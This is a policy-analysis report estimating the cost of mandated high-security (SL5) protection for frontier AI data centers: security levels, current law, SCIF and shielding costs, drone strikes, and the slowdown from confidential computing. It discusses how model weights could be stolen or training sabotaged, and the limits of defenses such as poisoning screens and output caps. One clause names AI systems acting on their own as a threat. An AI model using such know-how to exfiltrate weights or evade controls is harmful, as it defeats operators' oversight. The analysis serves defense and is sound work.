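# The cost of mandated high security for AI compute facilities, and who should pay it

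## What a mandate would require and how to count its cost

A frontier compute facility is a data center, or a campus of several, large enough to train or run the most capable AI models. These sites cost tens of billions of dollars each. The largest use at least a gigawatt of electricity, enough for around a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry through satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI estimated that thirteen large American sites held about 15 percent of all the AI computing power delivered worldwide by late 2025.

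The companies that own or rent AI compute facilities mostly decide for themselves how well to guard them. A high-security mandate would legally require them, for example as a condition of a license, to protect frontier facilities against well-resourced attackers, including hostile states. The cost would depend on what the mandate requires and on what operators would have spent without it. No itemized public estimate seems to exist for a facility at the highest level of protection, so any total has to be estimated by adding up the costs of individual measures.

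### Why states would attack these sites

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training, so whoever copies them has the model. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organization, built its study of AI security around weights because they embody the expensive parts of a model, which are its data, algorithms and computing. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the hardware to run the copy and the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. At the time, published estimates put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those prices are old, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running a stolen one explains the appeal of theft. Thiergart, a leader of the SL5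 Task Force, a cross-industry group that works on protecting AI labs from states, argued in the talk *Security* (2025) that a thief can also remove the developer's safety training.

Sabotage is a separate threat, and it remains even if a rival already has good models of its own. Thiergart argues that once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, progress could speed up further progress, and a lab that lost time to an attack might never catch up. Slightly corrupted training data, for example, could waste a great deal of computing before anyone noticed. Thiergart conceded that nobody knows whether recovery would take days or months, so this argument depends on a forecast of how fast automated research will move.

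The cost of a mandate depends partly on whether it aims to stop theft alone or sabotage as well. To stop theft, an operator has to control the machines that hold the model weights and every path by which data can leave them. To stop sabotage, it also has to protect the systems that keep the site running. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, note that an attack on power or cooling systems can shut down service without touching the chips.

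RAND counted 38 ways an attacker could get AI model weights, in nine groups that range from software flaws to bribery and armed break-in, and found that the vast majority have been used in the real world. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Heavy spending against one group does not make up for neglecting another, so a serious mandate would cover construction, networks, hiring and purchasing.

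### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker a system can withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What it should stop | Measures that enter at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
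| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled insiders | An insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, of which the top countries can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Complete network isolation of stored weights, eight independent layers |

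Cost and effort rise steeply up this scale, so a duty set at SL5 would be far more demanding than one set at SL4. RAND's 32 interviewees largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but split on SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state's best operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security agencies. It offered its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, and explicitly not as a compliance regime. A regulator who simply wrote "SL5" into a license would therefore be requiring something nobody had yet fully specified.

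The task force has begun to fill that gap with a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. The draft's building rules come from US standards for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence. They want frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They concentrate on items with long lead times, such as buildings and chips, because operators cannot add those quickly.

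### What the law requires today

The nearest thing to a mandate in the United States applies to Pentagon contractors. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of physical and cyber security standards for the AI systems the department acquires. It covers any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under contract (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks. The standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts (Kraus, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, 2026).

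That language is strong, but it applies narrowly. A lab that sells nothing to the Pentagon has no obligations under section 1513, and a contractor's duties should, as far as practicable, be tailored to the particular systems it handles. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against the cost of slowing AI development. Section 6601 of the same act, as listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), directs the National Security Agency to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-states, but such guidance does not bind private companies.

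Outside defense contracting, federal policy is voluntary. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft, which went out for public comment in July 2026, is a threat analysis that private organizations may choose to use. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the staff and the supply chain to other work. Guo and Tomlinson also report a lack of established standards and best practices specific to AI data center security. An official imposing a mandate now would have no finished federal standard to cite.

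President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for security assessments of frontier models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The same month, the Commerce Department required export licenses for two of Anthropic's model families, the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. Export controls govern who may receive a model, not how well the facility holding it is secured. Mills also reports a bill with mandatory provisions, the American AI Security Act, introduced on September 18, 2026.

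California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress by passing laws on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The most relevant is Illinois's, which from January 1, 2027 will require covered developers to adopt cybersecurity safeguards against theft of, tampering with and unauthorized access to model weights, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. That requirement falls short of making developers secure a whole campus against a foreign intelligence service.

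No country appears to impose that second duty on private AI facilities, but most of the evidence is American, and European, British or Chinese law may contain something closer. In Washington, the idea is still only a proposal. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) urged the government on November 30 to treat the security of frontier labs as its own responsibility and "not a private business decision". Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program that would give companies and government the option of SL5 rather than a legal obligation to have it.

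### Where companies stand

Companies do not publish their security levels, so the available estimates rest on expert judgment rather than audits. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with a few of the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4 and some labs much lower. An undated forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, also places most labs at SL2 to SL3 and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Thiergart's estimate was a year and a half old by December 2026, and companies may well have moved up since.

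Many of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 believed that many organizations, including some that build no frontier models, already had many of the basic measures in place. A RAND follow-up on protecting the research insights behind models similarly says that the lower security levels match practices most frontier developers might already follow. A cost estimate can therefore reasonably start from about SL3, provided it also shows how the cost changes if the true starting point is a level lower or higher.

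### Added cost and the baseline

The estimated cost of a mandate depends on the baseline, which is the security an operator would have bought anyway. Only spending beyond that baseline counts as a cost of the mandate. A company with tens of billions of dollars of equipment in a building would pay for fences, badge readers and a night shift of guards without any law. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator would spend $600 million on security on its own and that a mandate raised the total to $1.5 billion. The added cost would be $900 million, and reporting the full $1.5 billion as the price of the mandate would overstate it by two-thirds.

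The baseline is hard to set. It differs between companies, so the same rule costs a lab at SL2 more than it costs a lab at SL4. It also changes over time, because companies have more reason to guard their models as the models become more valuable. Even then, they will arguably spend too little, since outsiders bear part of the harm from a theft. Existing legal obligations also affect the baseline, so anything an operator must already do under a Pentagon contract or the Illinois act does not count toward the cost of a new mandate.

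A mandate also makes companies buy some protections earlier than they otherwise would. If a company would have bought a $1 billion set of protections two years later anyway, the mandate costs it only the use of that money for two years, or about $170 million at a 10 percent cost of capital. Outsiders can never directly observe the baseline, which is what the company would have done without the mandate. An operator hoping for a subsidy therefore has an incentive to say that it would have bought very little.

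### The model facility

To turn percentages into dollars, this section uses an illustrative campus with one gigawatt of computing equipment that costs $40 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026), which compares data centers in orbit with those on the ground, puts the cost of building a one-gigawatt ground site at $35 billion to $60 billion. Epoch AI's November 2025 estimate is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Foxconn, which builds AI servers, expects sites with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to its chairman's remarks in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The first two estimates are not independent, since van Berkel drew partly on Epoch AI's data. If anything, $40 billion is a little low for a site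 with the newest chips.

A gigawatt can mean the power that reaches the servers or the power that the whole site draws, including cooling. Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt is $44 billion by the first measure and about $30 billion by the second, for the same buildings and chips. The model facility is measured by the power that reaches its servers.

Van Berkel puts running costs at about $0.9 billion a year, of which roughly $0.6 billion is energy. A separate cost model by Epoch AI assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers that draw 71 percent of their maximum on average, and 14 percent extra for cooling and other overhead. Those assumptions give a similar energy cost of $0.59 billion a year. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives a higher figure, about $1.3 billion a year for power alone. It assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and its total matches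 a gigawatt running at full power all year. So $1 billion a year is a fair middle value for all running costs, though a site with expensive power would exceed it.

Epoch AI assigns $30 billion of its $44 billion total to computing hardware and the other $14 billion to land, buildings, construction labor, and mechanical and electrical equipment. McKinsey's *The cost of compute* assigns 15 percent to land, materials and site work, 25 percent to power, cooling and electrical equipment, and 60 percent to chips and computing hardware. The table divides the model facility's $40 billion both ways.

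| Part of the model facility | Epoch AI's split | McKinsey's split |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 68%, about $27 billion | 60%, $24 billion |
| Everything else | 32%, about $13 billion | 40%, $16 billion |
| – power, cooling and electrical | no separate figure | 25%, $10 billion |
| – land, materials and site work | no separate figure | 15%, $6 billion |

The two sources agree more than they seem to. McKinsey's breakdown covers worldwide AI investment up to 2030 and includes power generation and transmission, some of which is outside any one operator's site, so its share for chips should be lower. Van Berkel's breakdown gives computing hardware only 35 to 40 percent, which fits neither source, and the model facility uses only that paper's total.

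Epoch AI's cost model puts the yearly cost of owning the site at $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion for a gigawatt. The figure includes running costs and a yearly share of the purchase price. To get that share, Epoch AI multiplies the price of each purchase by a capital recovery factor, the fraction an owner must earn back every year to recover the money with a return over the asset's life. The factor is 0.24 for servers, which wear out or fall behind quickly, and 0.13 for buildings. Applying these factors to the model facility and adding $1 billion of running costs gives about $9 billion a year under either split, close to Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI's estimate rises to about $13 billion a year if computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

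### The four-part sum

With a baseline and a model facility in place, the added cost of a mandate is a sum of four parts:

*Added cost = extra construction cost + extra running cost + computing capacity lost + cost of delay*

Extra construction cost is the one-time premium for stronger walls, shielding, secure equipment and the like. Extra running cost recurs every year and covers guards, vetting, inspections and the additional staff hours that slower procedures require. Lost computing capacity is the work the chips no longer do because of encryption, isolation or stricter maintenance. At $8.5 billion a year, each percent of capacity lost costs the model facility $85 million annually.

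Delay is the hardest cost to estimate because it depends on what sits idle. A one-month delay costs roughly $0.7 billion if all the servers are installed, but less than $0.2 billion if the chips have not arrived and only the buildings and power plant sit unused. Neither figure includes the profit or research lead that an operator might lose.

Two of the four parts are one-time costs and two recur each year, so the one-time costs need to be converted to annual costs before adding the parts together. The capital recovery factor converts $1 billion of extra construction cost to about $130 million a year. If an operator loses 5 percent of its capacity and buys 5 percent more servers to make up for it, the total should include either the lost work or the extra servers, since including both would count the same loss twice.

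The most common mistake with figures like these is applying a percentage to the wrong base. Suppose that secure construction raises the cost of buildings by 20 percent. Buildings in the narrow sense, McKinsey's land, materials and site work, are only 15 percent of the capital cost of the $40 billion model facility. The premium is therefore $1.2 billion, not the $8 billion one would get by applying 20 percent to the whole project. If the same 20 percent applied to everything except the computing equipment, the premium would be about $2.5 billion to $3.2 billion, depending on whose cost breakdown one uses.

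A 5 percent price increase on $24 billion of computing equipment would add $1.2 billion, as much as the 20 percent premium on buildings. Computing equipment is an even larger share of yearly cost than of upfront cost, because chips wear out sooner than buildings. Spread over the life of the buildings, the $1.2 billion building premium comes to about $156 million a year, or 1.8 percent of the site's yearly cost. A security measure that slowed the chips by 2 percent would cost more than that.

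## Estimating the cost of the building and its physical defenses

The building is the easiest part of a mandate to price, because the US government has built rooms for secret work for decades and budgets for them by the square foot. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has the most specific building rules for AI. It starts from ICD 705, the US standards for secure intelligence rooms (SCIFs).

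### What the SL5 draft requires

Any system with a network path to a protected model must sit inside a hardened area that Thiergart and colleagues call a Red Zone. The strictest rules in a Red Zone apply to Weight Enclaves, the isolated groups of machines that work directly with model weights.

| Requirement | What it consists of | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SCIF construction | Soundproofed walls, floor and ceiling with no gaps, almost no windows, alarms on every entry point | Stops secret entry and eavesdropping |
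| Controlled entrances | Interlocking double doors with identity checks and sensors | Stops an intruder from following an employee in or using a borrowed badge |
| Shielding, known as TEMPEST | A barrier to radio waves, conditioned power lines, no wireless devices | Stops spies from reading data in the radio and electrical signals that computers leak |
| Protected cabling | Hardened, alarmed conduit for Weight Enclave traffic leaving a Red Zone | Stops wiretaps between buildings |
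| Shielded racks | Radio-proof enclosures around the cabinets that process weights | Contains leaked signals at their source |

The draft is stricter than the government's own rules in one respect. Thiergart and colleagues want protected cabling for all traffic, encrypted or not, while an ordinary SCIF needs it only for unencrypted traffic.

They require only an "applicable subset" of ICD 705, which they leave open. The choice depends on whether the aim is to protect only weights and encryption keys or also to stop sabotage, the theft of research ideas, and AI systems that act on their own. Several technical choices are also open, including how much radio leakage is tolerable, how strong the shielded racks must be, and whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A regulator would have to settle these points before anyone could quote a firm price.

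### What a SCIF costs per square foot

The most useful official source is a budgeting tool from the US Army Corps of Engineers, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012). It starts from the price per square foot of an ordinary office building and adds a percentage for each feature of the SCIF. For a SCIF of 50,000 square feet or more in the United States, the construction premium is 70 percent without radio shielding and 140 percent with it.

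A separate charge covers security during construction, mainly teams that watch the builders. At the highest threat rating, this charge adds another 120 percent without shielding, or 130 percent with it. In USACE's worked example, an unshielded 7,500-square-foot SCIF with a low or medium threat rating, the security charge was $227 per square foot, more than the $202 construction premium.

Those are 2012 prices, and the guidance expired in 2014. For a newer baseline, USACE's *SAS Standard Design Program Areas* lists $487 per square foot for a large Army headquarters at October 2023 prices. Applying the 2012 percentages to that figure, at the highest threat rating, gives the following premiums on top of the ordinary building:

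| Premium per square foot | Without shielding | With shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $341 | $682 |
| Security during construction | $584 | $633 |
| Total | $925 | $1,315 |

These figures rest on official percentages, but the combination is an extrapolation because the original tool was based on an office, not a headquarters. They also look high compared with commercial prices. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives an average range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot, and Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that construction often exceeds $500. Most commercial SCIFs are offices, and few would need protection against the most capable states.

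The price per square foot also depends on size. *The top factors and applications that increase the price*, by the SCIF builder Adamo Security, explains that halving a 600-square-foot SCIF does not halve its price, because any SCIF needs an alarm system, an access control system, a certified door and a project manager. An AI campus would spread those costs over a much larger area, which is a reason to expect a lower price per square foot than USACE's. However, an AI hall uses far more electricity per square foot than an office, which tends to raise the price because every heavy cable and cooling pipe that passes through a shielded wall is a possible leak that needs its own filter or seal.

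### Three designs for the model facility

The total depends mostly on how many square feet the rules cover. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, announced about 4 million square feet for 1.2 gigawatts. For illustration, the model facility has 3 million square feet of buildings, half for computer halls and half for power equipment, cooling and offices.

Building all 1.5 million square feet of halls as shielded SCIF space costs about $2.0 billion at $1,315 per square foot, or 5 percent of the campus's $40 billion price. About $1.0 billion of that is for construction and about $0.95 billion is for supervising the builders.

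The cost of supervising construction workers may be avoidable. Thiergart and colleagues let a company's own chief security officer certify the building, whereas a government SCIF needs an outside official's approval, and they are unsure whether self-certification gives real assurance. A mandate that required the government's supervision as well as its walls would cost nearly twice as much as one that required only the walls. Keeping the supervision but rating the threat as low or medium would still save about $290 million.

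Another option is to give the halls SCIF walls, doors and alarms but put radio shielding only around the racks that hold weights. The halls cost $1.4 billion. If the campus has 8,000 racks that draw 125 kilowatts each, and a shielded enclosure adds $50,000 per rack (an illustrative figure, not a quoted price), enclosing all of them costs $400 million and brings the total to $1.8 billion.

The saving is small because most of the money goes into the SCIF, and moving the shielding to the racks does not shrink it. Shielded racks save money over a fully shielded hall only if they cost less than about $73,000 each. The enclosures cost less if fewer racks hold weights, falling to $100 million if a quarter do. But training a frontier model spreads its weights across thousands of racks at once, so nearly all the racks on a campus built for training may hold weights.

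Building only 5 percent of the hall space (75,000 square feet) as a shielded SCIF costs about $100 million. This enclave could run about 50 megawatts of servers, enough to store weights and keys and serve a model to a limited number of users.

A small enclave would not meet the SL5 draft if the rest of the campus trained or ran the same model, because Thiergart and colleagues place every system with direct access to protected weights inside a Weight Enclave. The small enclave works only if the weights never leave it in readable form. That would require encrypted computing in the other halls, which would shift part of the cost from the building to the chips.

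Entrances and cabling hardly change any of these totals. Even at a generous $250,000 each, 100 double-door entrances would cost $25 million, and four miles of alarmed conduit at $1,000 a foot would cost about $21 million. Commercial data centers already have controlled entrances, so some of that spending belongs in the baseline. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that current standards rarely recommend sufficient control of leaked signals outside classified sites. Few operators would therefore have bought shielding without a mandate, so most of its cost does not belong in the baseline.

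USACE's percentages apply only to the cost of an office building. Applying the 140 percent construction premium to the cost of everything in the model facility except the chips would give $18 billion or more, because most of that cost is for power and cooling equipment.

### Blast and electromagnetic pulse

The building controls in the SL5 draft set no standard for surviving an explosion or an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon detonated high in the atmosphere produces such a pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics over a wide area. A mandate aimed at sabotage might add standards for both.

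The standard prices in the military's current pricing guide, DoD (2026), include only minimum antiterrorism features. They exclude stronger blast protection and any other features above the minimum, along with the installation of intrusion alarms and cybersecurity. Planners must also add money for design and unexpected costs, which DoD's formula for replacing a building sets at 9 percent and 5 percent. Applied to the construction premium for fully shielded halls, these rates add about $150 million.

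These allowances are assumptions, not market prices. Blast protection would cost $600 million if it added 10 percent to the model facility's $6 billion budget for land, materials and site work. Protection against an electromagnetic pulse would cost $300 million if it added 3 percent to the $10 billion for power and cooling equipment. A fully shielded hall would already provide part of the pulse protection, because the metal barrier that keeps signals in also keeps a pulse out. Generators, transformers and chillers outside the shielded area would still need their own protection.

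### New buildings and retrofits

Every figure so far is for a building that has not been built yet. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. Bisnow describes radio shielding as an expensive and comprehensive upgrade for many existing SCIFs, even though they already have most of the other security features.

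Retrofitting an AI campus with shielding would probably cost more in idle equipment than in the shielding itself. Workers cannot easily line the walls, floor and ceiling of a hall full of running servers. If each hall had to shut for six months, and idle time cost $0.7 billion a month for the whole campus, the lost use would come to $4.2 billion, twice the price of the shielding. Closing the halls one at a time would spread the loss out but not reduce it, because each hall would still lose six months.

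An operator could avoid most of that loss by doing the work when it replaces the chips, since the halls have to be emptied then anyway. For existing sites, a mandate with a deadline that matched the replacement cycle would therefore cost far less than one that forced every hall to close early. It would also leave those halls unprotected for several years, whereas Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for labs that may need to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

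### Checking against government facilities

The costs of the government's large, highly secure data centers give a rough check on cost estimates. Press reports put construction of the National Security Agency's Utah Data Center, which opened around 2014, at about $1.5 billion for 65 megawatts and roughly a million square feet. That is about $23 million per megawatt, compared with a common rule of thumb of about $10 million for commercial data centers at the time.

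If the whole difference were due to security, the premium would be $13 million per megawatt, or $13 billion for a gigawatt. Measured by floor area, the same difference is about $850 per square foot, or about $2.6 billion for the model facility's 3 million square feet. The two estimates differ so much because only about a tenth of the Utah site held computers, and a modern AI campus fits far more power into each square foot. The area figure is the better guide because the cost of walls and shielding depends on floor area, and it is close to the $2.0 billion for fully shielded halls.

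Even so, the comparison cannot separate the cost of security from Utah's other unusual costs. Part of the $850 came from following government purchasing rules and from providing the support buildings and utilities that the remote site needed.

Amazon's classified cloud is a newer comparison. In November 2025, Amazon announced up to $50 billion of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, totaling nearly 1.3 gigawatts. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt, which is oddly less than the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates for ordinary AI data centers.

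Classified space is surely not cheaper to build. Amazon's total combines its secret and top-secret regions with an ordinary government cloud, and the company can install its own chips, which may cost it less than Nvidia's. The words "up to" also mean the final cost could be lower. Differences like these could easily hide a building premium of 5 percent, so the announcement cannot confirm or refute the estimate, but it does make a premium of 50 percent or more hard to believe.

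### Drones and missiles

In March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and that damage at several sites had effectively taken its Bahrain region offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Customers had to move their work elsewhere, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

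The Bahrain site came under attack again in July. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard announced its aerospace force had targeted the hub. The claim that the site was destroyed comes from Iranian state media, but Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* also reports a cruise-missile strike. It adds that Amazon gave no date for completing repairs and that the UAE was considering underground data centers.

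AI data centers can be attacked without a war or a missile. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) toured an American AI data center, which they value at $2 billion, with former special forces operators. One operator described a strike that could disable a key component for under $20,000, and the site's head of security expected repairs to take at least six months. The cost estimate is one operator's view of one site, and outsiders cannot check it because the report censors the method. The report also says that simple, inexpensive add-ons could stop the cheapest versions of the attack.

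Spare parts may be the most useful defense an operator can buy. Harris and Harris found that many critical components were exposed and had waiting lists of several years. If the model facility kept spares worth 2 percent of its $10 billion of power and cooling systems, the $200 million stockpile would cost about $26 million a year. Assuming it prevented a six-month shutdown costing $4.2 billion, it would pay for itself if the yearly chance of such an attack were above about 0.6 percent. An operator that believed the risk was higher would buy the spares without a mandate, so their cost would count as part of the baseline.

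Operators have to rely on a government to intercept cruise missiles and drones. A Patriot battery, the American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, costs on the order of $1 billion with its missiles, and no company could buy one for its campus. American law also generally bars private companies from shooting down or jamming drones. An operator can still put up screens, spread out its transformers, bury cables and keep copies of its data at another site.

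States have long defended factories, ports and power stations from foreign armies without charging the owners, though some people would still argue that operators should pay for part of this defense because they chose to concentrate so much value in one place. Responsibility should be divided by who can act. Operators should handle the design choices that make an attack harder or recovery faster, and governments should handle air defense and retaliation. Harris and Harris lean the same way. They think perfect security is impossible, and want security strong enough that a state cannot attack without being identified and facing a credible threat of retaliation.

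The estimates below therefore exclude air defense. They also exclude burying the halls, because that would change the whole building rather than just add to it, though the operator would pay for it if a mandate required burial.

### A low, middle and high figure

The low figure covers a small shielded enclave and leaves the rest of the campus as it is. The middle figure covers a new building with fully shielded halls, which is the most natural reading of the SL5 draft for a campus that trains frontier models. The high figure extends SCIF construction and shielding to all 3 million square feet, including support buildings, and adds the allowances for blast, electromagnetic pulse and spare parts.

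| Part of the cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIF construction and shielding | $0.1 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Design and contingency | under $0.02 billion | $0.15 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Entrances and cabling | under $0.01 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Blast and electromagnetic pulse | none | none | $0.9 billion |
| Spare power and cooling equipment | none | none | $0.2 billion |
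| **Total** | **about $0.1 billion** | **about $2.2 billion** | **about $5.4 billion** |
| Share of the $40 billion campus | 0.3% | 5.5% | 13% |
| Cost per year | $15 million | $290 million | $700 million |

The percentages behind the SCIF line are official, but the floor area, the updated baseline price and the last two allowances are not. Commercial SCIF prices would lower the middle figure, even if their full cost were added to that of ordinary construction. At $500 per square foot, the 1.5 million square feet of halls would cost $750 million. Retrofitting occupied halls would raise the middle figure to more than $6 billion, mostly because of idle servers.

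## Estimating the cost of isolated networks and encrypted computing

Walls and shielding do not stop an attacker who gets in through the network or the software that runs the servers. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has separate rules for those routes. The equipment these rules require costs little compared with a $40 billion campus. The larger cost is lost computing, because encryption slows some of the work and isolation prevents some of it.

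### What the SL5 draft requires of networks and chips

| Requirement | How it works | Where the cost arises |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | The network for developing, training and internally using protected models has no outside connection | Screening outside data, replacing online services, no public customers |
| Weight Enclaves | Isolated machines hold the weights and run only tested, signed code | Testing and signing every program |
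| Cap on outgoing data | Hardware limits how many bytes per second can leave an enclave | Keeping more of the work inside the enclave |
| Paired encryptors | Two encryption devices from different makers sit in series on each link between sites | Equipment and spares |
| Chip-level protection | Accelerators (AI chips) decrypt data only internally, out of reach of the computer that controls them | Slower computing, and chips with new features |

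Training data and code still have to cross the air gap. Thiergart and colleagues send everything from outside to a physically separate staging area, where automated tools scan it for material meant to corrupt a model and people review what the tools flag. They concede that the best available detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. An operator could therefore spend heavily on screening without knowing whether it works.

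The cap on outgoing data is a backstop in case every other defense fails. If weights can leave only very slowly, a thief inside the network needs an impractically long time to copy them. Thiergart and colleagues leave the speed open. If, for example, a model's weights take up one terabyte and copying them should take a year, the enclave could send out about 32 kilobytes per second, or roughly 8,000 tokens of text per second at four bytes each.

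The cap allows very little output. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 5,700 tokens per second from a single server with eight chips. Two such servers would exceed the cap, and the model facility has thousands. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only final results. They note that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that needs to leave.

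The encryptors are the easiest item to price. Ten links between sites, with two devices at each end, need 40 devices. At an illustrative $250,000 each, these would cost $10 million, or $20 million with a full set of spares. The encryptors carry only the wider network's traffic, because each enclave must fit in one facility and large transfers of weights must travel on encrypted drives.

### How confidential computing slows a chip

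An ordinary computer, called the host, sends programs and data to an accelerator and collects the results. Whoever controls the host can normally read the model weights as they pass through it. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator while the chip processes it. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, notes that the study strongly recommends the technique at SL4 and SL5.

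The chip still has to decrypt the weights to use them. In a paper on confidential inference (running a trained model without exposing the weights or the user's data), Anthropic says that methods for computing directly on encrypted weights are not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI needs. So the protection depends on the chip's hardware.

Confidential mode barely slows arithmetic inside the chip. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran large matrix multiplications on Nvidia's B300 chip at 99.8 percent of normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands in and out of the chip. In confidential mode the accelerator cannot read directly from the host's memory as it normally does, so the host encrypts each item and copies it to a shared holding area, where the accelerator collects and decrypts it.

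Each crossing adds a fixed delay even if the message is tiny, and software that generates text makes several crossings for every token. The slowdown is therefore small for a chip that does a lot of arithmetic between crossings and large for one that exchanges many small messages, so no single overhead figure fits every kind of work.

### What the benchmarks found

Tinfoil published tests of inference and training in June 2026. It sells AI services that run inside confidential computing, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief executive, Verma, is also listed as a contributor to the SL5 draft. The tests, reported in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), used a server with eight B300 chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and one with eight H200 chips, from the older Hopper generation.

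Each comparison used the same model, software and settings, with confidential mode on in one case and off in the other. Most of the inference figures come from one run per setting. The training figures are median speeds over a steady stretch, typically 80 to 100 steps.

For inference, the measured delay between one token and the next grew by about 1 percent with software that Nvidia had adapted to confidential mode. With ordinary software, it grew by about 30 percent on busy chips and more than 100 percent on servers handling few requests. A 30 percent longer delay means about 23 percent fewer tokens per second. On the eight-chip B300 server, ordinary software running a large open model kept about half its normal throughput (work completed per second) with one request at a time, and 70 percent with 32 long requests at a time.

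The training tests covered fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on new data. Throughput fell 18 percent on the H200 server and 21 percent on the B300 server when the tests updated all of a model's weights. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, it fell about 30 percent on both. LoRA requires less arithmetic at each step but most of the same crossings. These large losses are more believable because a company has little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of its own product.

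Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports a much smaller performance loss from confidential mode. Its headline figure is 98 percent of normal performance, but its detailed results, for inference on a B300 system, show an average loss of about 4 percent, with a range of 1.0 to 7.5 percent across 14 combinations of load and prompt length. Nvidia reported no training results.

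The two accounts are compatible, because Nvidia tested software that it had helped to adapt. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found the same pattern on Nvidia's B200 chips. On one chip, standard software lost 34 to 39 percent of its throughput, but a modified version running a different model lost less than 1 percent. Much of the loss occurred because confidential mode made the software wait while the host read back each new token. Moving that step to a separate worker process removed the wait.

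Yin and Wang, who work for Phala, another company in this field, recovered 57 percent of the loss in one test by changing a single scheduling setting, but this only helps if someone knows to change it.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the remaining performance loss in training to encrypted traffic between chips and call it a hardware floor. Verma and Drean attribute it to a fixed setup overhead for each exchange, because Hopper chips lose nearly as much performance without encrypting those links. Under either explanation, operators cannot easily remove the loss by tuning software.

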